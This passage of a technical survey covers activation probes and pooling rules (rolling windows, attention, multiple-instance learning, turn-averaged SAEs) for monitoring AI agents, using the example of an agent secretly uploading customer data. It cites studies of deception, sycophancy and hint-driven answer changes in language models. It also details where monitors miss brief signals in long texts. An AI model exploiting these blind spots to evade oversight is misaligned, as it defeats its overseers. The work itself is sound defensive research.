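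The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each 10-token window and uses the highest average as the score for the whole text. Each token in a harmful request shares weight with only nine others, however long the text is, and a single stray token causes a false alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours. This kept the rates of missed requests and false alarms low without training on long texts.

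Attention trained on long texts did slightly better on both, so the architecture can handle long texts if it learns a large enough gap during training. Using long texts increased the training cost 22-fold.

There were too few test prompts to rank the better probes finely. There were 812 long harmless prompts, so 1.23% is ten of them. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks are whole multiples of 1/231, which suggests there were about 231 attacks. If so, MultiMax missed one, the selected probe missed seven, and the mean probe missed 229. The gap between the mean and the rolling window is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the rolling window and long-trained attention could be due to chance.

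The ordering of the rules also stayed the same when the thresholds changed. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that gave missed attacks a fifth of their previous weight, the selected probe missed 9.96% of long attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.37%. Attention missed 92.21% with no false alarms, and MultiMax missed 3.90% with a false-alarm rate of 3.33%.

MultiMax did worse with more heads, and with 20 it flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. The exact figure may not mean much, because probes that take a maximum when used varied a lot between training runs. An attention probe that switched to a maximum only after training flagged 43.97%. Switching did much less harm to the rolling-window probe, perhaps because its training already included maxima over small windows. With MultiMax scoring, that probe flagged 1.85% of harmless prompts and missed 1.73% of attacks.

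Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for new probes. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that take maxima over tokens. The best design missed 4.76% of long attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.72%. However, the search used some long texts to score its candidates, so the result doesn't quite show that short texts are enough.

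All these rates measure detection, so flagging a long prompt counts as correct even if the probe's highest-scoring window is 800,000 tokens away from the harmful request. Kramár and colleagues knew where they had inserted each request, so they could have checked whether that window overlapped it, but the published rates combine the three insertion points and don't include this check.

### Why the ranking changes on short texts

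McKenzie and colleagues found nearly the reverse ranking. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. The training texts were synthetic and about 20 to 200 words long. The test texts came from six other datasets and were at most 4,000 tokens long. Attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with only small differences between them, and the last-token probe did consistently poorly. The maximum and rolling-mean probes came close to the best three on only one dataset, a collection of medical dialogues.

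The researchers' explanation is that stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and only the mean, softmax and attention rules take every token into account. They suspect that specific words revealed the stakes in the medical dialogues, which would favor using the maximum token score. Length also matters, because a 200-token passage makes up 5% of a 4,000-token text but only 0.02% of a million-token one.

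Even so, the attention probe's mistakes include small examples of both failures. The probe gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. It also classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

The choice of design matters less when training and test texts come from the same source. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public datasets of this kind, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The median AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.983 for attention, 0.979 for both MultiMax and the rolling window, and 0.951 for a logistic regression from earlier work.

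*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules across 17 concepts and three models, mostly on passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule, which pools a passage in four chunks, reached an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was larger (0.042 to 0.113) for concepts that were neither very easy nor nearly impossible to detect. Changing the method for finding the concept's direction in activation space had a much bigger effect, about 0.15. Agarwal deliberately kept passage lengths within a narrow range, so these results give little evidence of how the rules would perform on much longer texts, such as a codebase.

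The best rule can depend on the topic. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, classified single sentences from company reports and news. The last token gave the best result for environmental topics, while the maximum gave the best results for social and governance topics. They also built paragraphs with known numbers of sentences about a topic, and found that a probe's mean-pooled score tracked that number. The mean therefore has the advantage of measuring how much of a text concerns a topic, which the maximum doesn't do.

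The last token has a clearer advantage on one task, predicting the next token of short stories. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), which tested this with Llama3-8B, the right token was among the top ten guesses 90.6% of the time when using the last token, against 56.0% for the mean and 32.2% for the maximum. This is unsurprising, since models learn to gather at the last position whatever they need to predict the next token. They may not also gather the information a monitor needs to detect a leak.

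The pooling rule also has to match how the probe was fitted. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) takes directions fitted at the last token of each text, uses them to score every token, and keeps the maximum. This did worse than reading only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC, which shows that a developer can't expect a last-token probe's scores to mean the same thing elsewhere in the text. The test doesn't show that the maximum is a bad rule, because it includes no directions fitted on all tokens.

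### Covariance pooling

Averages of single features can't show whether two features occurred on the same tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens, and one probe responds to customer data while another responds to uploads. Each probe has a mean of 0.5 if both respond to tokens 1 and 2, but also if the first responds to tokens 1 and 2 and the second to tokens 3 and 4. If we instead multiply the two scores at each token and then average the products, we get 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

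Covariance pooling does this for many learned pairs of directions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, who credit the idea to Dooms and colleagues and to Pearce and colleagues, write it as

$$\phi_{\text{cov}}(X)=\frac{1}{T}(XL)^\top(XR),$$

where $X$ has one row per token and $L$ and $R$ each project an activation onto $k$ learned directions. The result is a $k\times k$ table of average products, which a linear classifier then reads. Sarfati and colleagues used such probes, along with mean and attention probes, to estimate whether a model's forecasts were correct.

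A monitor can use the table of products to distinguish an agent that uploads customer data from one that reads customer data and later uploads something else. The table doesn't show where this happened, because reordering the rows of $X$ doesn't change it. The products are also divided by $T$, so a 200-token passage in a million-token run has as little weight as it would in a mean. Computing the products separately for each window of tokens would address both problems, but the monitor would have to store or compare many small tables.

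### Choosing a rule by signal length and text length

A simple model gives a rough idea of when each pool works. Suppose the scores of ordinary tokens vary independently around their average, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the signal raises the scores of $k$ consecutive tokens by $\sigma$. The monitor's threshold depends on the text's length and gives false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, and the monitor should catch the signal about 98% of the time.

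The signal shifts the mean of the whole text by $k\sigma/T$, while that mean varies by $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so the signal must be about $4.3\sqrt{T}$ tokens long for the mean to catch it. In a rolling window of exactly $k$ tokens, the shift is the full $\sigma$ and the variation is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, but the threshold must allow for about $T$ windows. The last column shows how far a single-token signal must stand out for the maximum to catch it.

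| Text length | Signal length needed, mean | Signal length needed, rolling mean | Rise needed by one token, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 137 tokens | 39 tokens | $6.3\sigma$ |
| 10,000 tokens | 433 tokens | 46 tokens | $6.8\sigma$ |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,368 tokens | 52 tokens | $7.2\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 4,326 tokens | 58 tokens | $7.6\sigma$ |

When the text becomes a thousand times longer, a signal must be 32 times as long for the mean to detect it, but only 1.5 times as long for the rolling mean. In the overnight run, the mean would need about nine whole steps of suspicious activity, while the rolling mean could detect a long command. Real scores are correlated, so both figures are probably too low, but the required length should still grow faster for the mean.

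The developer rarely knows the signal's length exactly. A window four times too long or too short halves the ratio of signal to noise. Running windows of 10, 40, 160 and 640 tokens side by side would ensure that any signal of 5 to 1,280 tokens is within a factor of two of some window's length, which preserves at least 71% of the best ratio. The extra windows add chances for a false alarm, but in this model they raise the necessary threshold by only about 4%.

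For a signal of $k$ tokens in a text of $T$, this suggests the following rule:

- If $k$ is well above $4\sqrt{T}$, use the mean. Attention may do slightly better when there is plenty of training data of the right length, but McKenzie and colleagues found the mean strongest when data was scarce.
- If $k$ is smaller than that but more than a few tokens, use a rolling window of about $k$ tokens, or several windows if $k$ is uncertain, and store the start of the highest-scoring one.
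- If the signal is only a token or two, use the maximum and store the token's number, but only if the probe separates such tokens from ordinary ones by seven or eight standard deviations.

If a signal raises each token's score by $2\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$, the mean can detect it at half the length and the rolling window at a quarter. In every case, the developer should set the threshold on harmless texts as long as those the monitor will read. This takes much less computation and storage than training on them, because it needs only one pooled score per text and no stored activations.

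## Reading a position or a layer from a probe trained on whole texts

With a rolling window, the monitor can store a position along with its score. But most probes learn from texts that each have a single label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", so training doesn't test whether the position is right.

### Four ways to name a place

Suppose a probe of this kind reads the upload in the overnight run. It gives scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3 to the four tokens of the command, 5 to the marker that ends the agent's turn, and 0, 1 and 0 to the three tokens of the tool's reply.

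A score map colours every token by its score, so the reviewer would see both the command and the marker highlighted. The highest-scoring token is the marker, which has no content for the reviewer to read. The four-token window with the highest mean score (3.25) runs from the second token of the command to the marker, so it would show the reviewer most of the command. An attention probe adds a fourth way to choose a location, the token with the largest attention weight, which may differ from the locations given by the other three.

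Attention weights sometimes pick out the right word. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained an attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. In the paper's example, the probe puts 38% of its attention weight on the one word in the reply that repeats the user's mistake.

All four methods return a place even when there is nothing to find. Some token always has the largest attention weight, and heat maps often rescale the weights so that the top one appears at full strength. A monitor should therefore report a place only when the score for the whole text passes its threshold. *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) follows this rule by reading attention weights only for inputs that the model classifies as positive.

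### Labels for bags and labels for members

Machine-learning researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s under the name multiple-instance learning. The training data consists of bags, each with many members, and only the bags have labels. For a monitor, the bag is a text and the members are its tokens or steps. Under the usual assumption, a bag is positive if at least one member is:

$$Y=\max_k y_k,$$

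where $y_k$ is 1 for a positive member and 0 for a negative one, and the learner sees only $Y$. The two kinds of bag are not equally informative. A harmless run of 2,000 steps supplies 2,000 correct labels, because every step in it is harmless. A harmful run shows only that at least one of its steps is harmful.

Much of the work comes from medicine, where a hospital may know that a tissue image shows cancer even though no one has marked the cells. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) introduced the attention pooling that many later methods build on. The method cuts each image into patches, computes a vector for each patch, averages the vectors with learned weights, and classifies the average. On 100 images of colon tissue, it classified 90.4% correctly, compared with 84.2% for a network that scored each patch and took the maximum.

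Ilse and colleagues give weaker evidence about location. The colon dataset came with labels for 22,444 cell nuclei, so they could have counted how often the largest weights fell on the right kind of cell. Instead, they show a heat map that matches the labelled cells fairly well by eye, and a bag of 13 handwritten digits in which the weights pick out every nine. They note that the network with patch scores tended to select only a few of the positive patches, which is enough to label the image correctly.

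Researchers in the field normally evaluated predictions for individual members by eye. *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) found that only a few studies had compared these predictions with real labels, while the rest showed examples or didn't check members at all. *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (2019) points out that even methods that score each member use the scores as a step towards predicting the bag's label, and don't penalise errors on members. *Sparse Network Inversion* says that attention has limits as a way to find the decisive members, and adjusts the trained model's input before scoring them again. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) objects that the original attention values ignore dependencies between members, although neighbouring patches usually share a label.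 *CAR-MIL* (2026) still trains with labels for bags only.

A monitor can classify every run correctly without locating any of the harmful steps. Suppose there are 100 runs of 2,000 steps, and 50 of them each contain one harmful upload. Monitor A flags only the step after each upload, where the tool confirms the transfer. It classifies all 100 runs correctly but finds none of the uploads. Monitor B flags every upload, plus one harmless step in each of the 100 runs, so it raises a false alarm on every harmless run. Both monitors make 100 errors in 200,000 steps, so they have the same step accuracy, 99.95%.

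*Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, gives a similar example of a classifier that is wrong about 1% of the members in every negative bag. Its accuracy is 99% on those members and 0% on those bags. Step accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a monitor locates rare events. The share of harmful runs in which the monitor identifies the right step is more useful.

Better training data can correct some errors like monitor A's. If the harmless runs also contain confirmations of permitted uploads, a probe that responds to confirmations will misclassify those runs, and training will push it towards something else. Without such runs, the labels may not contain the necessary information. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) describes an extreme case in which every bag has both a positive and a negative member. Every bag is then positive, so a learner can't tell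 from the labels which members are positive.

### Why the peak can miss the event

Ilse and colleagues assume that the members of a bag don't depend on one another. That is reasonable for separately encoded patches of tissue, but a poor approximation for a language model's activations, because attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Near misses don't solve this problem, because later tokens carry a trace of a harmful upload only in runs that contain one. The probe can therefore learn from the trace as easily as from the upload itself, and the trace may cover many more tokens.

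*Probing and Steering* includes a clear example of copied information. Its AI Liar test set has an honest and a deceptive version of each of 27 scenarios. The user's question and the assistant's answer are identical in both versions, and only the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) makes the answer a lie. The probes used only the activations on the answer, yet four of the five types reached an AUROC above 0.95, and the best reached 0.992. A score map could correctly show that the assistant was lying in the answer, but a reviewer who read only the highlighted words couldn't confirm it, because the evidence is in the system prompt. With 54 examples the exact scores are uncertain, but the effect is far too large to be noise.

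The peak can also fall just after the event. For sycophancy, probes that read only the last token of the reply did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.976 on texts like those in training and 0.879 on maths questions. The honest and sycophantic replies differ mainly in their final word, and the last token comes shortly after it. *Probing and Steering* cites Marks and Tegmark's observation that a word's own activation can mostly reflect which word it is, so the following token may be a better place to read what the whole statement means.

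Punctuation and end-of-turn markers are natural places for this, since they have little meaning of their own and come at the end of a clause or message. Markers can also take up much of a short text. They made up 53% of the tokens in the high-stakes training examples for *Probing and Steering*, which excluded them because they diluted the pooled signal. Excluding markers also keeps the monitor from selecting one as the location, but the peak may then move to the first ordinary word of the next message.

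A third problem is that pooling that concentrates weight on a few tokens may pick out just one from a long relevant passage. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained small language models on children's stories, then trained probes to recover each story's theme, topic, style and narrative device. These are properties of a whole story, which averages about 225 words. With softmax pooling, the probe often focused on a single token. A plain average also did poorly, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. Learned weights that didn't have to add up to 1 worked best. If a story is about pirates throughout, a monitor that picks out one word badly understates how much of the text is relevant, even if that word is relevant.

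Research on speech models has measured how much the choice of position matters. A speech language model reads audio as a sequence of short sound tokens, with a median of six per spoken word. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, tested whether the written form of a word could be read from the activations on its sound tokens. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to rank candidate words. A word counted as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates at any layer.

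| Positions checked within the spoken word | Words recovered (recall@10) |
|---|---|
| All positions | 61.7% |
| Last quarter | 38.6% |
| Last token | 33.9% |
| First token | 9.2% |

Reading only the last token recovered 55% as many words as checking every position. In 82.2% of cases where a word was readable at a layer, it was readable at no more than two positions there. Checking more positions gives more chances for a random match, but Sternberg and colleagues scored random words of similar frequency in the same way, and these did much worse. The first token did badly partly because the model had processed only the start of the word. A monitor for harmful actions may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to read every segment at one fixed position.

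Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations before an event can't depend on it. A monitor can store the token where the scores first rise as well as the one where they peak, and the reviewer can start at the rise and read backwards. The rise may come before the upload if the agent first writes about its plan, but then the plan is worth reading too.

### What token-level labels add

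The direct way to train a probe to locate something in a text is to label where it occurs. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim may be spread over a sentence.

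Obeso and colleagues had models write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinated and gave each token in an entity that entity's label. They discarded entities they couldn't reliably match to the original text.

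The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test with errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process identified 729 of 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Even a labelled entity is often longer than the mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The training penalty therefore has two parts:

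$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s\mathrm{BCE}\left(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\right).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probe's probability that token $i$ belongs to a hallucinated entity, $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of token $i$ and entity $s$, and BCE is a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The first part trains the probe to be right on every token, and the second trains it to give at least one high score in each false entity and none in a true one. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the second part gradually replaces the first. The second part is multiple-instance learning again, but each bag holds only a few tokens, so a peak on the wrong token is still within a word or two of the error.

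In detecting false entities in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.867, and a probe trained together with small adjustments to the model's weights reached 0.905. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.714. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the second probe caught 72% of the false entities.

Those rates would still leave a reviewer with many false alarms. If an answer contains 50 entities and five are false, the probe flags on average 3.6 of the false ones and 4.5 of the true ones. About 44% of the flagged entities are then false, compared with 10% if entities were picked at random.

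The AUC also measures something slightly different from location. Obeso and colleagues calculated it only over the entities that Claude had marked, so a high score on any other word didn't count as an error. And if some answers contain far more errors than others, a probe can raise its AUC by recognising unreliable answers, without distinguishing the false entities in them from the true ones. A stricter test would rank each entity only against others in the same answer.

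It is hard to say how much of the performance comes from the token-level labels. The closest comparison uses probes trained on short trivia answers, in which only the entity that answers the question was labelled. When tested on long answers, these probes scored about 0.10 AUC below probes trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. But the short and long answers differ in length and style as well as in how densely they are labelled. A clean comparison would train the same probe on the same long answers, once with token labels and once with a single label per answer.

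These labels are expensive to make but can be reused across models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own, with AUCs within 0.02. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same token-level approach but replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, and reports better detection. It also adds a training term that encourages sparse scores.

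Some errors have no single token to label. An answer may connect two real people who never met, so that both names are right and only the relation is false. Similarly, an agent's steps can be harmful only in combination. Packing customer files into an archive and uploading an archive may each be routine, so a label on either step alone would miss the harm.

### The layer that reads best and the layer that matters

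Developers usually choose a probe's layer by training a probe at each one and keeping the best. The scores are often nearly tied, so the best score doesn't show that the model represents the property at that layer in particular. *Probing and Steering* used layer 12, but the AUROC for deception on the training data was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20.

The paper also looked for the layers where a feature's direction has the most influence. It added the direction to the activations of an honest transcript and measured how much this shifted the model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive. It then chose the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

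| Behaviour | Layer where a probe reads it best (of 32) | Layers where adding the direction has most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situation | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the best layer for reading comes at least nine layers after the last influential layer. One plausible reason is that a probe works better after the model has combined all the relevant information, whereas a direction must be added early enough for later layers to use it.

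The right-hand column still doesn't show which layers cause the behaviour, because changing a model's judgement of a transcript is different from changing what it does. For sycophancy, the intervention strength that made replies to maths questions most sycophantic (9.4 out of 10, scored by a judge model, up from about 1) moved the yes-or-no answer the opposite way. Adding a direction also shows only what the model can respond to, which may not be what it used in the original run.

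The layer where a probe works best can have some causal influence on the model's output. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained a probe to recognise when a model's written reasoning about code identified a vulnerability. At the probe's best layer, they replaced the component along its direction with an average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for each of five random directions. The result is suggestive but not strong ($p=0.051$), and in 23 of the 59 cases they couldn't compare verdicts because they couldn't extract one from both outputs.

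### Activation patching, step by step

Li and colleagues also used activation patching to look for the place where a misleading hint takes effect. They gave DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with and without a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the professor's answer with it. A patching test on one of these questions works as follows:

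1. Run the model on the question without the hint and save its activations. Record the margin $m_{\text{clean}}$, the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the hinted one.
2. Run it on the question with the hint and record the margin $m_{\text{hinted}}$.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one chosen token and layer, replace the activation with the one from the first run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and record $m_{\text{patched}}$.
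4. Calculate how much of the original margin the patch restores:

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{hinted}}}.$$

If the margin is 3 without the hint, -2 with it and 0 after the patch, then $R$ is $2/5$, or 0.4. A value near 1 means patching this single activation is enough to undo the hint's effect. Repeating the patch across many tokens and layers maps where the hint matters.

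A high $R$ could also mean that patching this site changes the answer whether or not the hint changed it. Li and colleagues therefore compared the questions where the hint changed the answer with similar questions where it didn't, and looked for sites that restored more in the first group.

Li and colleagues ran seven tests, and only one came out positive, a scan of 144 sites (six layers at each of the last 24 input tokens). Even if no site had a real effect and the results were independent, the best of 144 would typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero by chance. The contrast was negative when they patched the selected sites together, and also when they chose sites on some cases and tested them on others.

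GPT-5.4, used as a monitor for the same behaviour, read the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the answer key, and correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced set as changed or unchanged by the hint. But a rule using only the final answer also got all 22 right, because in this set every changed case ended with the hinted answer and every unchanged case with the correct one. The classification therefore required no information about where in the text or the network the hint had acted.

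The negative result doesn't rule out such a place. The effect may be spread over many sites, so that no small set restores much by itself. The scan also went back only 24 tokens from the end, which left it far from the hint at the start of the prompt. And $R$ can be misleading when the hint has little effect. If the margin is 3.0 without the hint, 2.9 with it and 3.0 after the patch, $R$ is 1, although the patch moved the margin by only 0.1. Cases like this can inflate the average for the comparison group. Li and colleagues limited $R$ to between 0 and 1 and warn that differences in the denominator make the negative contrasts hard to interpret.

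Even a successful patch may not show where to edit a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used a form of patching to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, then edited the weights at different layers to replace that fact with another. The patching results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit. A patch shows that information passing through a site affects the output, but an edit elsewhere in the network can still change that output.

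### One dictionary for every layer

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, which makes it hard to follow a feature through the network. Feature 512 in the dictionary for layer 8 has no particular connection to feature 512 in the dictionary for layer 9, so researchers have to match features between dictionaries. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoid this by training one SAE on the activations from all layers, with each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature then has the same number at every layer, and researchers can compare its strength across layers.

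For a given feature and token, they calculate the share of its activity at each layer $\ell$:

$$P(\ell)=\frac{h(x_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'}h(x_{\ell'})},$$

where $h(x_\ell)$ is the feature's strength in that layer's activation. If a feature has strengths of 2, 6 and 2 at layers 10, 11 and 12 and is off elsewhere, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%.

Lawson and colleagues found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, but at different layers for different tokens. The variance of the layer at which a feature was active was about a hundred times larger across many tokens than for a single token. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, since each layer adds to the previous layer's output. In larger models, more features were active at several layers.

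A monitor that reads one fixed layer could therefore miss a feature on some tokens and catch it on others. But part of the effect may come from the SAE's design, which keeps only the strongest features in each activation (32 in the main experiments). A feature can drop out because others have grown stronger, while it is still present in the residual stream.

The shared dictionary is also less accurate for some models. It left 30% of the variance in activations unexplained for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with about 8% to 11% for the Pythia models, a family of small research models. Like a probe, the dictionary shows only where a feature is readable.

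## Features averaged over a turn or a document

An SAE that reads every token gives the reviewer of the overnight run about 50 million feature activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, shorten the list by averaging the activations of each turn before the SAE reads them. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a conversation and take the residual stream vector $x_t$ at one layer for every token $t$ in a turn $T$.
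2. Average the vectors: $\bar{x}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}x_t$.
3. Train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct $\bar{x}$ from a short list of active features.
4. To read a new turn, average its vectors and encode the result.

The average has as many numbers as a single activation, so existing SAE code works without changes. Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using about 1.58 million assistant turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The dictionary has 32,768 features, about 128 of which are active per turn.

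If a turn has 500 tokens and each token has 50 active features, a per-token SAE produces 25,000 feature activations. A turn-averaged SAE with 50 active features produces 50. For the 2,000 steps of the overnight run, the total falls from 50 million to 100,000. (Many of the 50 million are repeats, because one feature can be active on hundreds of tokens.)

### What averaging removes

Each token's vector is the turn's average plus a remainder:

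$$x_t=\bar{x}+(x_t-\bar{x}).$$

The remainders add up to zero over the turn, so the average contains nothing of them. Der and colleagues argue that much of a token's vector has to encode the current word and what comes next, and that this information mostly cancels out because it changes from token to token. Topic, tone and behaviour survive the averaging because they are present on many tokens. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones.

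In one example from Der and colleagues, the model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The per-token SAE had features for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the mistake. They picked this example by hand from 316,000 held-out turns because the contrast was clear.

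Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, made a more systematic comparison on a different model, using averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Of 1,000 randomly chosen features, 34.8% represented a stable meaning or function when the SAE was trained on averages, compared with 17.2% for a per-token SAE. They also removed cue words such as "wait" and tested whether SAEs could detect backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. The SAE trained on averages caught 66% of cases, while the two per-token SAEs caught less than 5%.

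Wang and colleagues point out that averaging features also preserves surface detail. If an agent writes every line of a turn as a bullet point, the formatting is as constant as the topic, so the average preserves it equally well.

Averaging can hide a brief event. Suppose a 500-token turn is about a database, and the direction for "database" has a strength of 2 on every token. The turn also contains a 20-token upload command, on which the direction for "upload" has a strength of 10, and 0 elsewhere. In the average, "database" still has a strength of 2, but "upload" has only 0.4. The same dilution weakens a mean-pooled probe, but here "upload" may also rank too low to be among the 128 or so features on the list.

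Attention can help, because later tokens may carry a trace of the upload. If 200 tokens after the command each carry a strength of 1, the 500-token average rises from 0.4 to 0.8. But an agent often explains its plan first and makes the tool call at the end of its turn, so few tokens follow the call. The wrong answer of 95 is weak evidence that brief events survive averaging, because that whole turn is only about 20 tokens long.

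### Picking out a turn and describing it

Der and colleagues compared five ways of listing a turn's features. For the per-token SAE, they scored each feature by either its total or its highest activation over the turn, then kept the top 128. They did the same for a nested SAE, which learns to reconstruct single tokens with its whole dictionary and turn averages with half of it. Claude wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the lists on 2,000 held-out turns.

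| Feature list | Right turn chosen from ten | Head-to-head wins as a description | Average rank among five | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

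In the first test, the judge saw one feature list and ten turns and had to say which turn the list came from. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Per-token features did best because their descriptions often refer to specific words.

This test is the closest of the tests to localisation, but the nine wrong turns were chosen at random. The steps of an agent's run share a project, a writing style and often the same files, which are the properties that turn-averaged features describe best. Accuracy would probably be lower if the wrong turns were neighbouring steps from the same run, and it would probably fall more for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones. The test also runs in the opposite direction to a monitor's task, which starts with a question such as "where was the upload?" and looks for the turn.

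The second test measures how fully a list describes a turn. Claude first summarised the turn under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and intended audience, and the judge then chose the list that covered more of the summary. Turn-averaged features beat the per-token maximum 79.7% of the time. The 87.9% in the table averages four opponents, including the two nested lists, which were weak. Nearly all the headings concern the turn as a whole, and Claude was told to avoid quoting or paraphrasing it, so a feature that picked out the exact upload command would earn little credit. A high score therefore shows that the features can describe a turn overall, but not that they would reveal a brief event in it.

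The size of the preference depends on the judge. Der and colleagues reran the comparison with prefill, in which the judge's answer begins with text the researchers have written. With prefill, Sonnet preferred turn-averaged features to the per-token maximum only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, preferred them 84.4% of the time with prefill and 67.8% without. For Sonnet without prefill, the paper reports two figures, 79.7% and 74.8%, and Anthropic gives 77% in its short account.

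When the judge ranked all five lists together, turn-averaged features came first only 44% of the time. The turn-averaged list also came first by a small margin on the similarity scores, which don't use a judge. But those scores still depend on descriptions that Claude wrote after seeing highlighted tokens for the per-token features and whole turns for the turn-averaged ones. The evidence that turn-averaged features do better is fairly convincing, but the exact percentage may not be reliable.

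Turn-averaged features also seem to work on texts much longer than those in training. Der and colleagues averaged over each of two documents, of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, roughly 150 times the length of a typical training turn. The features identified macroeconomics in a financial report and computer graphics in a research paper, while the per-token lists missed both. These subjects run through much of each document, so the examples don't test whether a subject confined to one short passage would still be detectable after averaging.

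### Tracing an output to earlier turns

An attribution graph estimates which features led a model to produce an output. Its nodes are active features and possible output tokens, and its edges estimate how much one node affects another. Researchers start at the output and follow the strongest edges backwards.

With per-token features, the graph quickly becomes too large to read. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, with 128 features at each of four layers, it can have 128,000 feature nodes. Der and colleagues use one node per feature, turn and layer, which reduces this to 5,120. The weight of an edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ is

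$$W_{A\to B}=a_A\cdot\frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A}\hat{d}_A\cdot g_t.$$

Here $a_A$ is the activation of $A$ in its turn, $T_A$ is the set of tokens in that turn, and $\hat{d}_A$ is the direction $A$ represents. The gradient $g_t$ measures how $B$ would change if the residual stream at token $t$ changed slightly.

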